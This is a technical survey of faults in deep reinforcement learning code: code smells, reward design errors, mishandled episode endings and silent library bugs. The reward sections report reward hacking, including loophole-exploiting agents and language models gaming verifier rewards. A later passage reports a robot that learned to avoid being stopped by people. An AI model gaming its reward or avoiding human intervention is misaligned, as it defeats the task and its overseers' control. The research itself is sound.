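| Deployment infrastructure | 21.3% | 1,091 | 78% | 37.6 | 48% |
| Environment | 14.0% | 1,303 | 76% | 32.9 | 81% |
| Data processing | 11.8% | 657 | 67% | 14.2 | 76% |
| Loading and saving the agent | 11.1% | 905 | 58% | 76.0 | 71% |
| Communication | 5.9% | 1,133 | 81% | 98.0 | 24% |
| Displaying the environment (servers only) | 5.6% | 8,039 | 90% | 244.4 | 52% |

Haj Yahmed and colleagues found that environment questions were the most viewed among the groups that occur on every platform, although infrastructure questions were more numerous. The distinction between the two groups is subtle, since trouble configuring a Docker container (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run) counts as infrastructure, while trouble configuring Gym counts as environment. View counts help to account for people who read answers but never post, and the ranking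 by views matches the survey, in which the environment also came first. Of the respondents who had encountered environment problems, 65% called them highly severe. A few old, widely read posts can still raise an average, which may explain why questions about displaying an environment on a server without a screen averaged 8,039 views.

Haj Yahmed and colleagues also conclude that communication between the parts of a system is the hardest of the shared groups. One developer, for instance, needed to connect a game written in C++ to a learning algorithm written in Python. But communication accounts for only 5.9% of the 357 posts, or 21 posts. If 81% of those have no accepted answer, the median of 98 hours is based on four answers. The figure for displaying an environment is based on two answers. Only about five respondents had encountered communication problems, and none said they took high effort.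 The researchers also suspect that some of the posted questions were unclear, because readers gave them low scores. The evidence that environment problems are widespread in deployment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that communication is the hardest part.

### General code smells

Both studies depend on people noticing a difficulty. Researchers can instead scan working code for smells, which make the code harder to understand or change.

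In *Prevalence of Code Smells in Reinforcement Learning Projects*, Cardozo, Dusparic and Cabrera (2023) scanned 24 projects for eight general types of code smell and found 1,090 instances. Twenty were popular GitHub projects that use Q-learning, including deep Q-learning, and four were sets of examples from ACME, a research framework written by reinforcement-learning engineers.

| Smell | Threshold | Number found |
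|---|---|---|
| Long method | 38 lines in a function | 293 |
| Large class | 29 lines in a class | 217 |
| Multiply-nested container | 3 levels of lists or similar structures inside one another | 184 |
| Long parameter list | 5 inputs to a function | 147 |
| Long scope chaining | 3 levels of functions inside functions | 105 |
| Long method chain | 5 linked steps to reach a value | 85 |
| Long ternary expression | 54 characters in a one-line choice between two values | 42 |
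| Long lambda function | 48 characters in an unnamed function | 17 |

Nested containers have the clearest connection to reinforcement learning. Programmers often store states, actions and transitions as lists within lists, so a line of code has to pick out, say, the first coordinate of the last position. Code like this makes it easy to read the wrong number without causing an error. In the Deer project, 29 of the 60 nested containers were in files that define environments.

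The ACME examples had fewer smells, averaging 2.90 per 100 lines compared with 4.16 for the GitHub projects. Cardozo and colleagues considered these proportions similar and inferred that reinforcement-learning algorithms are inherently complex. But the averages weight every project equally, so one 42-line ACME example with three smells raises the ACME average. Counting all lines together gives about 3.7 smells per 100 lines for GitHub and 1.7 for ACME, which makes the programmers' experience look more important.

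Cardozo and colleagues did not scan any ordinary software for comparison, which can change how smell counts are interpreted. According to *On the Prevalence, Evolution, and Impact of Code Smells in Simulation Modelling* (2024), Jebnoun and colleagues compared 59 deep-learning systems with 59 traditional ones and found no significant difference in how common smells were. The thresholds that Cardozo and colleagues used also come from general Python programming, and even a small neural network can easily take more than 29 lines to define. They recognise that the limits may not suit reinforcement learning.

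Totals from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on which rules each study used. The eight rules above produced about one smell per 28 lines. *Automatic Identification of Machine Learning-Specific Code Smells* (2025) reports that MLpylint, a tool that looks for smells specific to machine learning, found 5,380 in ten million lines, or about one per 1,900. In *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics*, Agh, Cimendag and Wagner (2026) ran two tools on the same 279 projects and found general smells 41 to 94 times as often as machine-learning ones. In the 22 reinforcement-learning projects, the machine-learning smells mostly concerned the handling of tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks process. But the machine-learning tool checked for only 12 patterns, such as failing to clear old gradients before calculating new ones, and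 none of them involved a reward, an agent or an environment.

### Smells specific to reinforcement learning

Filip's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Detection of Code Smells in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, fills part of this gap. Filip first read the code of ten projects and recorded 69 occurrences of 13 kinds of smell. One script, which trains a DQN agent for 100,000 steps to control traffic lights, has its settings written directly into the code and never tests the agent after training. It also doesn't save the agent during training, so if the program crashes near the end, the developer has to start again.

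Filip then built a tool that examines the structure of Python code without running it. In 51 projects, it found 4,872 smells, which Filip divides into six categories.

| Category | What the tool looks for | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter | Settings written directly into the code; no use of a tuning library | 1,459 |
| Evaluation | No separate test of the trained agent | 1,217 |
| Training | No intermediate copies of the agent saved; evaluation mixed into the training function | 1,104 |
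| Code style | No proper log of the run | 968 |
| Agent | Random actions in place of a learned policy; empty actions sent to an environment with several agents | 122 |
| Environment | A second copy of the environment created only to record a video | 2 |

To check the tool, Filip went through five small projects by hand and alone decided which smells were real. On average, 81.8% of the smells the tool reported were real (its precision), and it found 74.7% of the real smells (its recall). For all five projects combined, it found 118 of 187 smells, or 63%. Results varied widely between projects. In a collection of short, self-contained training scripts, 69 of 71 reports were correct, but the tool missed 47 other smells, mainly because it did not recognise the names of some settings. In a project that teaches an agent to paint, a third of the reports were wrong. The tool examines each file separately,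 so it reported that the training script never saved the agent, although the script did so by calling a function in another file.

Mistakes of this kind probably inflate the total considerably. About 23% of the evaluation smells were in files that define environments and another 15% in test files, where code for evaluating an agent would not normally appear. The counts in the four largest categories are also almost perfectly correlated across projects (0.965 to 0.995). Filip takes this as a sign of shared structural problems, but a simpler explanation is that several rules produce one report for every file that lacks something, so a project with more files gets more reports in every category.

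The agent category is even less certain. In the manual checks, all three smells of this type that the tool reported were wrong. DQN deliberately takes random actions to explore, and the tool flagged these as an agent with no policy. One of Filip's own examples is also doubtful. A script from the driving simulator SMARTS receives rewards but does not use them, which Filip considers harmful to learning. However, the agents in that script choose every action at random and never learn, so they don't need rewards.

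The environment came near the top of both surveys, but the tool found only two environment smells in 51 projects because of its rules. Of the 69 smells Filip found by reading code by hand, ten involved environments that the program created twice or never closed. The finished tool counts only creating an environment twice as a smell. It also never runs the program, so it can't detect a simulated robot that moves incorrectly or an observation that lacks something the agent needs.

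Counting smells is a good way to find habits that developers do not think of as problems, such as training without saving, but it shows little about how serious those habits are. Filip gives every smell the same weight, and neither Filip nor Cardozo and colleagues tested whether programs with more smells learn worse or contain more faults.

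## Faults in the reward function

The reward was the most common difficulty in the survey by Morovati and colleagues, and developers cannot tell whether a reward is right by scanning for code smells. Most faults in a DRL program lower the return, which gives the developer a symptom, but a faulty reward can leave the return high because the return is the sum of the faulty rewards. In 1998, for example, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on part of every lap.

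### Weights, gaps and loopholes

A hand-written reward is often a weighted sum of several terms, and the weights determine which behaviour is best. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for each metre and loses 2 for each unit of energy. If walking a metre takes 0.6 units, the robot earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 per metre, so the best policy is to stand still. Terms can also interfere with each other during learning. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to catch a basketball and throw it into a basket, but the reward for catching kept the agent from exploring throws.

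A sparse reward, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, avoids the problem of choosing weights for reward terms but may give the agent nothing to learn from. If random actions almost never reach the goal, nearly every transition in the training data has a reward of zero. On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, Lee and colleagues measured an average success rate of 17% with sparse rewards and 74% with the benchmark's detailed rewards. The sparse reward correctly described success in every task, so the fault was a mismatch between the reward and the learner.

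Other rewards are incomplete, and Thomas and colleagues have a fault type for those that do not account for every course of action the agent might take. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that an outcome the reward does not measure has no effect on the agent's return. A car rewarded only for progress may accelerate and brake violently, because its reward does not include passenger comfort. The opposite mistake is to count an outcome twice. A penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both cover damage to the car, which makes their combined effect hard to judge.

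A loophole is a way to earn reward without doing the task, and exploiting one is known as reward hacking. To check for a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of an episode that contains the odd behaviour with the return of the same episode with that behaviour edited out. If the episode scores higher with the behaviour, the reward encourages it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used two handwritten policies to test suspected loopholes in the walking and crawling rewards of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. One policy hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as successful trained policies. Neither involved learning, so the loophole had to be in the reward. The paper also covers automated methods, which run into the same loopholes, as do language models whose reward comes from a verifier.

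### Scaling, shifting and clipping

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are best. It can still change whether the agent finds one. A reward 100 times larger makes the errors in the value function about 100 times larger, so a learning rate that worked before may now produce updates that are too large. This is why Thomas and colleagues treat poor scaling as a fault.

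Adding a constant to every reward is riskier because it can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step in a maze, so the best policy is to leave as quickly as possible. If the developer adds 2 to every reward, each step earns 1 and the best policy is to stay inside. In a task that never ends, the constant would raise every policy's return equally. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that earlier research on constant shifts had overlooked this difference.

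Clipping limits rewards to a set range. Mnih and colleagues recorded every positive reward in seven Atari games as 1 and every negative reward as −1, so that one learning rate would suit all the games. The agent therefore cannot distinguish a large reward from a small one. Two rewards of 1 count for more than a single reward of 100, so an agent that maximises the clipped return may not maximise the game's score.

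### How shaping can change the best policy

Developers often deal with sparse rewards through reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide the agent. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this without changing the task. The developer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising the state is, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

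F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The cyclist would then have lost as much for riding away as it gained for riding back. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the developer knows more about the environment.

The guarantee has a condition that is easy to miss. Over an episode of T steps, the added rewards come to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

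Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it again, so only the first and last potentials remain. The starting potential Φ(s₀) does not depend on the agent's actions, so it cannot affect the choice of policy, but the final potential can, because those actions determine where the episode ends.

Take a task with two possible endings, γ = 1 and a starting potential of 0:

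| | True return | Final potential | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ending B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ending A is better, but the agent learns to choose B. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more extreme case. One goal gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it is in practically every DRL program.

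The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where the episode stops. In the example, B's shaped return then falls to 0. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but the problem remains because the potential of the second-to-last state is then left over. Thomas and colleagues include a non-zero final potential in their taxonomy.

Grześ also sets the final potential to zero in episodes that a time limit cuts off, as do Müller and Kudenko. This is correct if the program counts no reward after the cut-off. A program that handles truncation properly adds the estimated value of the last state, and in a shaped task that estimate is already lower by Φ(s_T). The potential in the last shaping reward cancels this reduction, so setting that potential to zero would create an error.

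Correct shaping can also fail to help. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent on a 25-by-25 grid and used the ideal potential, the true value of each state. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. With this potential, the best actions earn a shaped reward of exactly 0 and all others earn less. If the Q-values start at 1, every action looks worse after the agent has tried it, so it has to try them all. If they start at −1, a poor action may look better than the untried ones, and the agent keeps repeating it.

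The classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, but newer methods let the potential change during training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential, so the developer does not have to design one. The paper proves that learning converges when the agent stores its value estimates in a table. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews 12 families of adaptive methods and concludes that the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of learning remains unresolved.

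### Rewarding means as ends

Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for moving to a more promising state, but not for staying there. Many hand-written reward functions reward the agent for every step it spends in such a state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go wrong in a task with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave has a small chance of taking it to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay as long as it likes or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state.

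Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer rewards the intermediate state with 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. Under this faulty reward, going round the cycle yields about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state yields 1. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 on every step, which is the worst possible result.

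Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little of a state's value into its reward has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble where valuable goals are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat. They also show that a standard method for learning rewards from people's choices can produce the same error, because people choose things for their consequences as well as for their own sake.

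### The discount factor

The discount factor can change the best policy as much as the reward can. A reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, when γ is 0.99, and about 0.61 when γ is 0.999. If an agent can have 1 now or 10 after 500 steps, the later reward is worth 0.07 in the first case and 6.1 in the second. An agent that ignores the later reward when γ is 0.99 is correctly maximizing the return it was given.

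The right value of γ also depends on how long a step lasts. If a developer halves a simulator's time step, a reward that was 500 steps away is now 1,000 steps away, and γ has to rise from 0.99 to about 0.995 to give it the same weight. Knox and colleagues therefore include the length of a time step in the description of a task, along with the reward, the discount factor and the conditions that end an episode.

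### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92% of the 24 practitioners they surveyed had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. To study the consequences, they used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

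Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. Each score was an average of only ten runs, so chance must have reordered many rewards with similar results. But when they repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times, the differences held up. One reward gave an average total of roughly 13,000 when γ was 0.99 and 94,000 when it was 0.8. The choice of algorithm also mattered. In a smaller test with 107 rewards, one reward scored 232,055 with a version of DQN and 107 with A2C, a policy-gradient method.

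Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to solve the task in an hour. Most were PhD students, and all had researched or used reinforcement learning or taken an in-depth course in it. They each chose a reward, an algorithm and settings, and could win a bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. Of the 30, 53% chose a reward that did not describe the task correctly in every layout, so even a perfect learner would have ended up with the wrong policy. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones.

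One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to drink forever, because an agent at the water can collect 0.3 on most steps, while a walk to the food risks thirst and a penalty of 1 per step. The order of the rewards still looks sensible if one state is compared with another. In the study, 83% of participants ranked states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the incorrect rewards.

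Almost everyone (97%) added guidance to the reward, although all the available algorithms could learn the task without it. In the test with 107 rewards, the plain one, which gave 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise, performed best for both PPO and A2C.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had fitted their reward too closely to one algorithm or group of settings. This figure is less convincing than their evidence for incorrect rewards because it depends on a threshold. They counted a participant if any of that person's earlier rewards beat the final choice by 20,000 points with any of three standard algorithms. That margin is 2% of the highest possible total, and testing several earlier rewards with three algorithms gives many chances to exceed it. The evidence for incorrect rewards still comes from one simple task and a one-hour session, and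 professionals with weeks to spend may catch more of their mistakes.

### Rewards in published driving research

Published reward functions contain similar mistakes, despite having had more time and review. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten of them in detail with help from their authors. They developed eight checks for reward functions, where failing any of the first four reveals a problem and failing any of the rest is only a warning.

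| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed whether it was safe |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Does it contain a loophole? | One known case, a racing car that always kept to the centre of the track |
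| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 who described their process did |
| Is the description of the task incomplete? | 9 of 10 were |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions they could calculate gave the car that crashes a higher return, because the reward for progress outweighed the penalty for crashing.

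The third check measures how much risk a reward function allows. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 1, a crash halfway earns −9 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and parking then score equally when there are nine successful trips for every crash, or one crash per 95 kilometres. Any safer driver scores better than a parked car. Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the published reward functions. Even under the strictest one, driving would score at least as well as parking for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

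The calculation leaves out discounting, which almost all the papers used in training, and one of the nine tasks was a racing game. Neither point is likely to explain a gap of that size. A more serious objection is that a heavy crash penalty may teach an agent early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a developer can start with a light penalty and increase it to its true value as the agent's driving improves.

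Applying the checks requires judgement. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, found no other general framework for validating rewards, and considers it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a setting as complex as driving.

### Automated reward design

Much recent research uses a language model for the trial and error of designing rewards. Eureka has the model write several rewards as code, trains a policy with each, and has the model revise the best reward using statistics from training. Lee and colleagues added a model that describes what went wrong in videos of the trained agent. On the 12 tabletop tasks, the success rate was 90% for their method, 87% for Eureka, and 74% for the human-written rewards.

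Success rates don't show how the agent did the task. Lee and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package and pushing it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package. With their own method, it reached full success by the second round, but it was leaning on the package with its torso. Given a video of this, the model rewrote the reward so that forward movement counted only while both hands touched the package. The score for how well the behaviour matched the instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1, then rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

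A language model gave those ratings from videos, and the method searches for rewards that a similar model rates highly, so part of the gain may reflect the model's preferences. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides some evidence on how far to trust ratings made from video. Two of its researchers judged from videos whether trained agents had completed the task. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark's score on simple robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly on humanoid tasks (0.26), partly because speed and force are hard to see. In one task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pushed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

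The same study compared six automated methods with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best on three of four groups of tasks, and the others were hard to tell apart. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, such as keeping the best version of a policy from a training run instead of the last. Further rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the reward's weights and seldom changed its structure. Higher scores did not guarantee sensible behaviour. Nine of 67 policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

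These methods need a simulator in which failures are harmless and cheap. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method for tasks that lack one. Two language models, one playing the person with a goal and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable quantities. For a pandemic, these might be the number of critically ill people and the strictness of the lockdown. The program then makes up pairs of outcomes, asks which outcome in each pair is better, and calculates weights that fit the answers.

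Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving. The resulting rewards ranked 500 sample episodes much closer to the true reward's ranking than rewards written directly by a language model did. Giving the language model a very detailed description of the goal often produced no better reward than giving it none. But the preferences came from a formula or a language model, not from people. The sample episodes also came from agents trained on the true reward, so they may not include the strange behaviour of an agent that exploits a flaw in the new reward.

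### Program or specification

When an agent exploits a loophole in the reward function, the learning algorithm has worked correctly. Google DeepMind (2020) therefore attributes such behaviour to a mistake in specifying the task, not a flaw in the algorithm. Knox and colleagues agree, and object to the term "reward hacking" because it blames the agent. This view supports Nikanjam and colleagues' decision to leave rewards out of their taxonomy of program faults, but it does not settle every case.

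A non-zero final potential is a fault in the program, and a reviewer can find it by comparing the code with the formula, without asking what the developer wanted. A driving reward that omits passenger comfort is a fault in the specification, because the code may do exactly what the developer intended. A wrong weight can be either kind of fault. Knox and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which defines the problem, from shaping, which is part of the solution. A developer may freely tune the shaping to make an agent learn faster. Tuning the true reward for that purpose changes the task, and is justified only if the developer has learned something from the agent's behaviour about what the task should be.

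Most developers write one function that both specifies the task and shapes learning, so nobody can tell which part contains a mistake. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the two parts separately and reporting both returns, which also makes a disappointing agent easier to diagnose. If the shaped return rises and the true return does not, the shaping is the first thing to check. If the true return rises and people still dislike the behaviour, the specification is wrong. If neither rises, the cause may be a reward too sparse to learn from, a fault in the learner, or a reward that gets lost between the environment and the training code.

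## Faults in the exchange between agent and environment

An agent can train on wrong rewards even when the reward function is correct, because a mistake in the code can alter the rewards as they pass from the environment to the training code. The same can happen to observations, actions and the signals that mark the end of an episode. These mistakes put incorrect transitions into the training data, often without an error message.

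Many programs interact with the environment through Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym. To start an episode, the program calls *reset* and gets the first observation. The policy picks an action, and the program passes it to *step*, which returns the next observation, the reward, a flag for termination, a flag for truncation and extra information. When either flag is true, the program calls *reset* again. It calls *close* when it no longer needs the environment.

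### What each fault puts into the data

A simple example is a corridor with positions 0 to 3. The agent starts at 0, always moves right, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching position 3, where the episode ends. A correct program stores the transitions 0 → 1 and 1 → 2 with no reward, then 2 → 3 with a reward of 1 and a termination flag.

| Fault | What the program stores | What the data suggest |
|---|---|---|
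| Missing step: the program picks actions but never sends them | 0 → 0, again and again | Moving right does nothing |
| Stale observation: each observation arrives one step late | 0 → 0, 0 → 1, then 1 → 2 with the reward | The goal is at position 2 |
| Missing end flag | 2 → 3 with the reward but no flag | More reward may follow after position 3 |
| Unused reset: the program resets the environment but keeps the old observation | 3 → 1 at the start of the next episode | The goal leads back into the corridor |

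The unused reset does little harm to the values by itself, because a correct target for 2 → 3 leaves out the value of position 3. If the end flag is also missing, the two faults create a loop in which the agent seems to reach the goal every three steps forever. With γ at 0.99, the value of position 2 then rises from 1 to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99³), or about 34.

Developers seem to find a missing reset or close easy to deal with. In the survey by Nikanjam and colleagues, nobody rated either fault as hard to find and fix. The Breakout program that never closed its environment also produced an error. But respondents could only rate faults they had noticed. Gou and Lu found that RLinf, a training framework, never closed its environments. Programs outside the framework reconnected to it 3,190 times in 25 minutes without raising an error.

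The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the environment before training by taking 100 random actions and checking that every observation lies within the environment's declared limits and every reward is a number. This should catch an array of the wrong size, but not a stale observation, because that observation was valid one step earlier.

### When a time limit looks like the end of the task

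Suppose a robot is walking well when a time limit stops the episode. Its last step earned a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the network estimates the next state's value at 50. This is a truncation, so the learning target should be 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. A program that treats the time limit as the end of the task uses a target of 1.

Later work usually cites *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) for its account of this mistake. The same state can have a target of 50.5 in the middle of an episode and a target of 1 at the time limit. The agent cannot tell the two cases apart unless its input includes the time, so the network learns a value between the two targets.

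A simple case shows how large the error can get. Let a robot earn 1 per step forever in a state that never changes. With γ at 0.99, the true value of that state is 100. If the program treats a limit of T steps as the end of the task, each step appears to have a 1-in-T chance of ending it:

V = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)V

The learned value is about 91 with a limit of 1,000 steps, 67 with 200 and 34 with 50. The error depends on how often the agent runs out of time in each state, which changes as its behaviour changes. It can therefore change which actions look best, whereas an equal error in every state would not. In some of the simulated robot tasks that Pardo and colleagues tried, ordinary PPO kept up at first and then levelled off, because better agents survived long enough to reach the limit more often.

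Correct targets made a large difference in Pardo and colleagues' experiments. They used these targets to train PPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Earlier researchers had found that larger replay buffers badly slowed learning in a small grid task. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they corrected the targets, buffer size hardly mattered. The larger buffers had kept old transitions that recorded where an earlier policy ran out of time, which was no longer relevant to the current one. A developer who saw only the slow learning would probably have tuned the buffer size.

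*Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports better results from correct targets, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that reach the time limit more readily. Pardo and colleagues list several reasons why programs with the fault often still perform reasonably well. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, the observations may contain clues about the time, or the discount factor may be low enough to hide the problem.

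### Time limits that belong to the task

Some tasks do end at a fixed time. The *Gymnasium* paper (2024) gives the example of a race. If the episode terminates after a set number of laps, the agent should plan for exactly that distance, but if it is truncated there, the agent should drive as though the race will continue.

When the time limit is part of the task, the target of 1 is right, but the agent needs to see how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which jumping gives a reward of 1 and every later step gives a reward of −1. The best policy is to jump at the last moment. An agent that cannot see the remaining time cannot learn this policy, so its best option is never to jump.

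They also compared three agents on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. The first agent treated the limit as the end of the task and had no clock. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. The second also treated the limit as the end but had a clock, and it stayed put if both goals were out of reach. The third treated the limit as a cut-off and went for the more valuable goal, however far away it was. The second agent behaved correctly for a task that ends at the limit, and the third for a task that continues past it.

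The choice between termination and truncation also comes up when a person stops a robot during training. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), researchers first recorded each stop as a termination. The robot learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers had set no penalty for a stop, but termination acted as one because it took away all later reward. They therefore switched to recording each stop as a truncation.

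Correcting a program can also make it perform worse. In Weights & Biases' *MountainCar v0 Regression Investigation*, developers looking into a drop in DQN's score on a task in which a car has to climb a hill found that turning off the correct handling of time limits made the program work again "for our particular set of hyperparameters". The report does not establish why, but those settings may have suited the faulty targets.

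### Why Gymnasium has two flags

Older versions of Gym returned a single flag, called *done*, for both kinds of ending. The reason for the ending was in the extra information, where many programmers never looked. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a common mistake was to calculate the target like this:

y = r + γ × (1 − done) × V(s′)

Since version 0.26, *step* has returned separate flags, and the correct formula uses only one of them:

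y = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′)

The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, gives its reasons in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. In July 2022 its developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial", and only one handled truncation correctly. The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* call most implementations of DRL algorithms incorrect but give no count. Four tutorials are too few to support such a broad claim, although beginners copy from tutorials like these.

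The developers considered keeping *done* and storing the second piece of information inside it, but rejected the idea because old programs would have kept running and ignored the new information. Returning an extra value breaks those programs, so their owners have to look at the code. However, a programmer can still combine the two flags into one and use the result in the old formula.

Libraries also differ in what ends an episode. In Atari games with several lives, losing one can count as an ending. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that this option is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium but on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, and that it can have a large effect on performance. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared versions of PPO in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* and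 found that differences in maximum episode length can matter as well.

### Automatic resets

When a program runs several copies of an environment at once, their episodes end at different times, so the software resets each copy automatically. This creates a problem because the program has to handle both the last observation of the old episode and the first of the new one. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes three ways Gymnasium can handle this.

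| Mode | What *step* returns when an episode ends | What the training code must do |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step | The last observation of the old episode | Skip the following step, in which the environment resets and ignores the action |
| Same-step | The first observation of the new episode | Fetch the old episode's last observation from the extra information |
| Disabled | The last observation of the old episode | Reset the finished copies itself |

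In same-step mode, a program can easily use the wrong state in its target. If the walking robot's new episode starts in a state worth 80, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2 instead of 50.5. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents fast routines for this kind of calculation, warns that the value stored after a truncated step belongs to the next episode. Using the right observation requires an extra pass through the network, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) acknowledge that programmers often skip this pass to save time, assuming that episodes are never truncated. According to PyTorch's documentation, Gym versions before 0.22 did not return the final observation at all, so programmers using those versions could not use it in the target.

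In next-step mode, a program that stores the step it should skip records a transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next, with an action that had no effect. PPO estimates each action's advantage by adding up prediction errors over many steps. In *The Value of Autoresetting*, pseudo-rnd-thoughts explains that this sum must also restart at every episode boundary, or the results of the new episode will affect the advantage estimates for the old one.

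Gymnasium changed from same-step to next-step resets in version 1.0 (October 2024) and has offered all three modes since version 1.1. Towers warns that the modes can't be converted into one another automatically, so programmers have to write training code for a particular mode. Code that never fetched the hidden final observation could have kept running after the change while storing one false transition per episode.

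### Silent faults in published libraries

Gou and Lu list nine silent faults, several of them in widely used libraries. They found some of the nine while building PlugRL, software that lets the environment and the training code run as separate programs.

| Software | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| RLlib | An agent with no last observation received a reward of 0 instead of its real reward |
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | An agent lost the rewards it earned during its opponent's move |
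| PettingZoo 1.22 | The software converted one-dimensional continuous actions to whole numbers |
| SuperSuit | Information from the reset overwrote the episode's last observation |
| A StarCraft wrapper for the algorithm MAPPO | The program trained on filler steps of dead agents as if they were real |
| Gymnasium 1.3 | The log left out the first reward and first step of most episodes |
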